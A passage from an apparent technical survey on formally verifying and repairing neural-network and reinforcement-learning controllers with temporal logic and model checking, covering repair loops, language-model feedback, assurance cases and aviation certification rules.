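In this comparison, Trainify satisfied only the requirements that ordinary training also satisfied, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported 16 out of 16. Part of the reason is that Yang and colleagues used different requirements for some tasks. Their mountain car requirement forbids accelerating to the left when the car is moving right at high speed at the bottom of the valley. Jin and colleagues' requirements concerned the car's position and speed, not its choice of action. Yang and colleagues argue that splitting boxes does nothing to discourage a forbidden action.

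The requirements don't explain every difference between the results. For B2, both papers require the system to reach its target and use a network with two layers of 20 neurons. Jin and colleagues found 27 violations by the ordinary policy, whereas Yang and colleagues, who say they used the same training settings, proved that their ordinary policy has none. Two training runs can produce different policies, and the exact target regions may also differ. The comparison therefore shows that Reintrainer worked on these tasks, but not that it is better than Trainify in general.

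Yang and colleagues also state that their penalties don't change which policies are optimal. If so, the penalties can help training find an optimal policy that satisfies the requirement, but only if one exists. If none does, the loop can succeed only by stopping at a policy that earns less than the maximum reward.

### Counterexamples to a certificate

Some methods train a Lyapunov function V, a kind of certificate described earlier, along with the policy. Its value must fall by at least some fixed ε at every step until the policy reaches the goal:

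V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε,

where x′ is the state after x. A solver looks for a state where the value falls by less. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, describe earlier tools that keep the policy fixed and use these states to retrain the certificate. Another method, Neural Lyapunov Control, retrains both.

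Such a counterexample may reflect a fault in the certificate rather than the policy. For example, the policy may lead straight to the goal while the certificate assigns the wrong value to one state on the way. Retraining the policy could then damage behaviour that was already correct.

### Returning the verdict to a language model

If a language model writes the controller, the checker's verdict can be used as feedback to improve the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) converts a model's answers to driving tasks into automata and counts how many specifications each one satisfies. It then fine-tunes the model to prefer answers with higher counts, using the counts in place of human ratings. In a driving simulation, the model satisfied more specifications after fine-tuning. AgentLTL's compliance score, described earlier, serves a similar purpose for tool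 calls.

Counting satisfied requirements discards most of the information in a counterexample. The original toy satisfies the no-reduction requirement but not keep-raising, while the repair that lowers the rate after *up* satisfies keep-raising but not no-reduction. Each satisfies one of the two requirements, so they rank equally. Fine-tuning changes the model that writes the controllers, so each new controller must still be checked.

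Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives a language model more detailed feedback and has it write the weights of a small network directly. This is possible because ReLU neurons can encode rules. For the toy, let g be 1 in a good network and 0 in a bad one, and let h be 1 if the previous action was *hold* and 0 otherwise. The neuron

max(0, g + h − 1)

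outputs 1 only when both are 1. A large positive weight from this neuron to the output for *up* changes the rule for "good after *hold*" and leaves the others as they were. A network trained in the usual way rarely has one neuron per rule, so editing its weights is less predictable.

The language model first writes all the weights of the policy network from a description of the environment and the requirement. It then receives states where the network doesn't choose an optimal action, and edits the weights. Finally, COOL-MC and Storm calculate the probability that the policy satisfies the PCTL requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model receives that probability, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and edits the weights again. The feedback doesn't identify the states that cause the violation.

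Gross tested two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three environments with 17 to 14,551 states. In all 18 runs, the first network that the model wrote already reached the best possible probability, so the final repair step had nothing to do. A further six runs used a stricter requirement for a taxi, which must finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel:

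P≥1 [¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2].

All six ended with a policy that satisfies the requirement. In one of them, the first network satisfied the requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The second step raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of satisfying the requirement fell to 0. This is possible because the share counts every state equally, including states the taxi never reaches, while one wrong action on the taxi's route can break the requirement. One round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1.

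That was the only one of the 24 runs in which feedback from the model checker repaired a network, and the repair only undid damage from an earlier step of the same procedure. Checking the first network and keeping it would have been enough. The experiment gives good evidence that checking catches regressions, but little evidence that a language model can repair a faulty policy from the model checker's verdict. The networks were small, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, yet 40 of the 95 answers had the wrong number of weights or layers.

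Gross also checked the six taxi networks from the first experiment on three jobs instead of two. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original requirement applied only to the first two jobs, so neither the feedback nor the proof covered the third.

### Whether the loop ends

For requirements on a single decision, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, state repair as an optimisation problem:

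minimise J(θ) subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in 𝒳.

Here θ is the weights of the network f, and 𝒳 is the set of inputs to which the requirement applies. The function s is at least 0 exactly when the output is allowed. J measures the loss of performance, for example by the training error or the distance from the original weights.

The set 𝒳 usually has infinitely many inputs, so no solver can list all the constraints. The loop uses only the constraints from counterexamples found so far. In each round, it finds weights that satisfy them, and a verifier then searches 𝒳 for a new violation, which becomes another constraint.

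Repair can go on forever, as in this small example. Suppose the output is θ − x for inputs x from 0 to 1. The output must never be negative, and performance is best when θ is as small as possible, so the answer is θ = 1. The loop starts at θ = 0. If the verifier returns x = 1/2, the loop sets θ to 1/2. If the verifier then returns 3/4, 7/8 and so on, θ approaches 1 but never reaches it. A verifier that always returns the worst violation would return x = 1 first, and the loop would end after one repair.

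Boetius and colleagues prove that the repair loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons if the verifier always returns the worst violation. They also prove that it may not end if the verifier can return any violation, or if a ReLU network has to satisfy a requirement on an unbounded set of inputs. The question remains open for ReLU networks with requirements on bounded sets of inputs, such as the usual ACAS Xu requirements.

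In their experiments, repairing ACAS Xu networks and an image classifier was consistently faster with a verifier that stops at the first violation than with one that searches for the worst. Searching for the worst violation often saved rounds, but each search took longer. Requiring a small margin may also help. If the loop in the example requires an output of at least 0.01 at each counterexample, θ rises by more than 0.01 per round, so the loop ends within 100 rounds.

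A loop that never returns to a rejected policy must end if the number of possible policies is finite. The toy example has four rules with three possible actions each, which gives 81 policies. But a loop that considers only the latest counterexample can cycle through the same policies forever. It might change "good after *up*" to *down* to fix keep-raising, find that this breaks the no-reduction requirement, change the rule back to *hold*, and start again. Keeping all earlier counterexamples as constraints prevents this. No loop can succeed if the requirements conflict, as keep-raising and stability do.

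### Keeping ordinary performance

A repair can satisfy every formula without being useful. A controller that always chooses *up* satisfies both of the toy example's requirements, since it raises the rate at every step and never lowers it, but it would keep flooding a bad network with packets. Neither formula covers bad network conditions, and nobody thought to specify them because the original controller already handled them correctly.

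The performance measure J is meant to exclude such repairs. If J counts changed rules, always choosing *up* requires three changes, whereas changing only "good after *hold*" requires one. But a small change to a network's weights can still cause a large change in behaviour, and a network with low training error can still fail seriously on rare inputs. Engineers can also write the behaviour they want to preserve as formulas, such as G(bad → down), and include these in every later check.

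### Testing a repaired policy

Old counterexamples can catch a fault that returns, but they no longer provide independent evidence that the policy is safe, because the repair has made the policy pass them.

Fresh test runs avoid this problem, but their results still depend on the chosen scenario. Fremont and colleagues tested the retrained TaxiNet on the same scenario that supplied its training images, whereas the original network had learned from a different set of images. The improvement from 55% to 82% holds for that scenario but could be smaller on another runway or in conditions the scenario omits.

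Passing a test also becomes weaker evidence when the team repeats the test after each repair. A policy that violates a requirement in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random runs. If a team produces 20 such policies and tests each on 300 new runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The team should therefore test the policy it finally chooses on new runs that it did not use for training or selection. A model checker's proof is just as strong however many earlier policies failed the check, because it covers every trace of the model.

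## What the results support in an assurance argument

A model checker proves properties of a model, but a regulator or customer wants to know about the real system. An *assurance case* connects the two through a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. For example, the claim might be that an aircraft stays close to the centre line while it taxis, and the evidence might include a proof, test results and flight records.

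### The claim that a successful check supports

Marzari and colleagues define an LTL check by four items, ⟨f, M, 𝒳₀, φ⟩, where f is the policy, M is the model that produces the trajectories, 𝒳₀ is the set of initial states and φ is the formula. The verdict is "violated" exactly when some trajectory from 𝒳₀ fails φ. An assurance case also needs to specify which states count as making each proposition true and which program does the checking.

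Take the toy controller with the rule "good after *up*" changed to *up*, and suppose that NuSMV has checked it. With every condition in place, the claim is:

The second version of the rule table satisfies F G good → G F up, where "good" means that the last step lost no packets. NuSMV checked this over runs of every length, starting from a bad network with *hold* as the previous action and letting the network change freely between good and bad.

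Each condition needs its own evidence, and each can stop being true.

| Condition | Evidence for it | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | a fingerprint of the weights file, and a comparison of the checked and installed versions | retraining, rounding the weights to save memory, a new processor |
| Environment model | recorded runs in which the model permits every step | a network or an aircraft that does something the model rules out |
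| Starting states | records of how the system starts and restarts | a restart in the middle of operation |
| Propositions | measured error rates of sensors and detectors | a new camera, a changed threshold |
| Formula | expert review, vacuity tests, sample traces | a new use, or harm that occurs while the formula holds |
| Checker | a second tool, or a proof that a separate program can check | a bug, or an unreported limit on the length of runs |

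The starting states are easy to overlook. If the toy's computer restarts in a good network with *hold* stored as its previous action, the controller holds for as long as the network stays good. It can therefore violate the requirement even though the proof was correct. With the other repair, which changes "good after *hold*" to *up*, the claim needs no condition about how the system starts, because the k-induction proof covered runs from any state.

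The policy condition can fail without retraining. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of the rules emerging in Europe and the United States, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that developers train a network on powerful computers and then move it to limited hardware on the aircraft, which can introduce small differences. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to document this conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the network's behaviour. If the hardware changes later, they have to work out which evidence to redo. Equal accuracy is not enough for a formal proof, because a converted network with the same test score may still choose a different action for one input, and that action can violate G(p → q).

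How much the checker itself needs checking depends on whether it returns a counterexample. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) suggests that a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An engineer can easily verify a counterexample by replaying it. A verdict of "no violation" provides nothing to replay, so the argument relies on the tool unless the tool also writes out a proof. The conflicting verdicts on the congestion controller Aurora show that this reliance is a practical concern.

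If each of the six conditions has at most a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 12%. Such percentages are usually guesses, but a team that already has a proof will often gain more by measuring its detector's errors than by running a second model checker.

### How much four kinds of result show

The deadline requirement is that the controller never goes five good steps in a row without raising the rate. The original toy controller violates this requirement but could still produce three of the four results in this table.

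| Result | What it covers | Could the faulty toy produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for unbounded runs | every run of the model | no |
| No violation up to k steps | every run of the model with at most k steps | yes, if k is 6 or less |
| n clean simulated runs | the simulated scenarios, with a violation rate of at most about 3/n | yes, with about 98% probability for 300 seven-step runs in the mostly bad network described earlier |
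| A monitor that has not fired | what the real system has done so far | yes, if the network never stayed good for more than five steps |

An unbounded proof is the strongest result about the model. A check bounded at k steps is just as good if the system never runs longer than that. For example, a check of the video streamer Pensieve up to k chunks covers every video with at most k chunks. For a controller that runs all day, a bounded check covers only the first k steps.

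A calculated range of possible outputs proves a safety requirement only if the range contains no unsafe value. If it partly overlaps the unsafe region, the network may or may not violate the requirement. However, one of Marzari and colleagues' definitions calls a policy unsafe exactly when the whole range lies in the unsafe region. If negative outputs are unsafe and the range runs from −1 to 5, there is no violation under that definition, yet the network may well output −0.5. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that such ranges can be too coarse to show whether a property holds.

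The silent monitor is the only result in the table that comes from the real system, so it doesn't depend on an environment model. But for many liveness formulas the alarm can never go off. Even when it can, the lack of alarms is weak evidence if the input condition rarely arose, and no evidence if it never did. A report on a monitor should therefore include how often the requirement applied. If the network stayed good for more than five steps on 200 independent occasions without an alarm, the violation rate on such occasions is probably below 1.5%.

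Proofs and monitors complement each other because a monitor can check the conditions that a proof assumes. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) calls for similar monitoring. The system should check whether the range and distribution of its inputs stay within its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. An LTL monitor can check ranges and the order of events, but checking a distribution requires statistics.

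### What a counterexample does to the argument

Fremont and colleagues found in simulation that TaxiNet, the taxiing network, often failed to meet its requirement to bring the aircraft close to the centre line and keep it there, for example in dim light and where another runway crosses.

A single failed run disproves the claim that the aircraft always meets the requirement in the simulator, but not the claim that at most 1% of runs fail. If a counterexample comes from an over-approximation and can't be replayed, the claim being checked may still be true, but it remains unproven.

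An applicant could leave the network unchanged and narrow the claim, for example to taxiing in full daylight away from the crossing. The applicant then has to show that the aircraft stays within those conditions. A plane that taxis the length of the runway must pass the crossing, so a pilot would need to take over there. Narrowing can also make a claim vacuous. This would happen if the toy's keep-raising claim covered only networks that keep turning bad.

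Fremont and colleagues retrained the network instead. After a repair like this, a failed run can serve as a *regression test*, which engineers repeat after every change to see whether an old fault has returned. The test has to rerun the simulation with the same starting position, weather and time of day rather than replay the recorded images, because a repaired network steers differently and so receives different images.

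Retraining on a broader set of images didn't fix the failures at the crossing. A failure that survives a repair can supply a condition for a run-time monitor, such as

G(near crossing → pilot in control).

This rule is easy to check if the aircraft gets its position from a source other than TaxiNet. The pilot needs enough warning to take over, so the region counted as "near" has to begin well before the crossing.

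Engineers can use failures in service in the argument in the same way if the system records enough data. EASA's Issue 02 suggests recording enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. Engineers can then check the recording against both the formulas and the environment model.

### What aviation authorities accept

Conventional aircraft software follows the DO-178C standard. Its formal-methods supplement, DO-333 (2011), explains how developers can use methods such as model checking to produce some of the evidence that would otherwise come from tests. They have to justify the assumptions behind the analysis and show that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false. DO-333 allows temporal logic but doesn't require it.

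DO-178C fits neural networks badly. Developers normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Developers also measure how much of the code their tests run, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100% coverage in a neural network, because every input passes through all the neurons.

A new standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to fill this gap. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

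The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. It will also exclude roles more critical than level C on aviation's scale, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. TaxiNet learned from labelled images, so it could qualify if its role were no more critical than level C. Aurora and Pensieve learned by reinforcement, which the committee has left for a second issue. EUROCAE plans to report by 30 June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

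EASA's guidance is changing faster, although the newest parts are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for a consultation that closed on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this version adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. Bezzecchi and colleagues had reported that EASA would at first accept only supervised learning, and nothing at levels A or B. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos argue that existing aviation rules give developers of reinforcement-learning systems no adequate way to show compliance.

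In its 2026 overview, EASA asks for defined requirements, verification, robustness tests and monitoring in operation, but doesn't mention temporal logic. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't mention it either, but they report that EASA is exploring formal methods for neural networks and run-time monitors as ways to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet those objectives. Outside aviation, a draft ISO/IEC specification on testing AI systems lists model checking among the formal techniques. A developer can therefore offer temporal-logic evidence, but has to persuade the authority that it is relevant.

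In *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. They checked the network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. The network doesn't control anything, so the project didn't test methods for closed-loop systems. EASA concluded that formal methods tools need further development before they can handle larger models.

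The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Collins also developed a small network, at the low criticality level D, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved a method for showing that the network complies. Collins described the network, its operating conditions and its training data, and supplied test results for accuracy and reliability.

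The FAA has also listed characteristics it wants developers to cover, including the expected error, the sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of the data. These describe how a model maps inputs to outputs, so a requirement such as keep-raising would probably belong in the safety assessment of the whole system. However, the FAA also objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product, and a proof about a fixed set of weights is evidence about the latter.

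The evidence for an assurance case is weaker for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules. Monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. A developer could cite it as one safeguard among several, but not as proof that the agent will complete its tasks safely.

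### Whether the evidence is worth its cost

Supporters value model checking because it covers every execution of the model. Manganaris and colleagues also argue that a formula can describe behaviour over time more precisely and concisely than a reward function or a set of demonstrations.

Another advantage is that the assumptions are written down. A model checker can't run until someone has specified which steps the environment can take. Simulation depends on assumptions too, but they may be hard to find in thousands of lines of code. A reviewer who reads "the network can change freely at every step" can ask whether that is true and have the check repeated with a different assumption.

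Most proofs about sequences of decisions cover only small networks or simple environments. This is a strong objection to a proof for a whole driving system or a general-purpose agent. It is much weaker for a small controller of a system with well-understood physics, or for a simple program that can override a large network, and it doesn't apply to a monitor.

Doubts about the environment model are harder to resolve, especially when the policy relies on a camera. Recorded runs can show that a model is wrong, but no number of them can show that it permits everything that might happen. The best available response is to monitor the assumptions during operation and have a safe action ready in case an assumption fails. This works better for an aircraft on a taxiway, where it can stop, than for one in the air.

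SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation on the draft standard instead treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable error. On that view, an authority mainly needs to know how often a network fails, which a plain LTL verdict doesn't show. A single counterexample would then lead to an investigation of how common the failure is, but wouldn't by itself rule out approval.

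The most serious objection is that a requirement can leave out the harm that matters. TaxiNet's formula concerns only the distance from the centre line, so an aircraft that follows the line satisfies it even if it hits a parked truck. No checker can detect this omission, because the truck isn't in the formula and may not be in the model. Engineers have to look for it by listing the ways the aircraft could cause harm and matching each to a formula or other evidence. For the truck, that evidence would have to come from another system, because TaxiNet doesn't detect obstacles.
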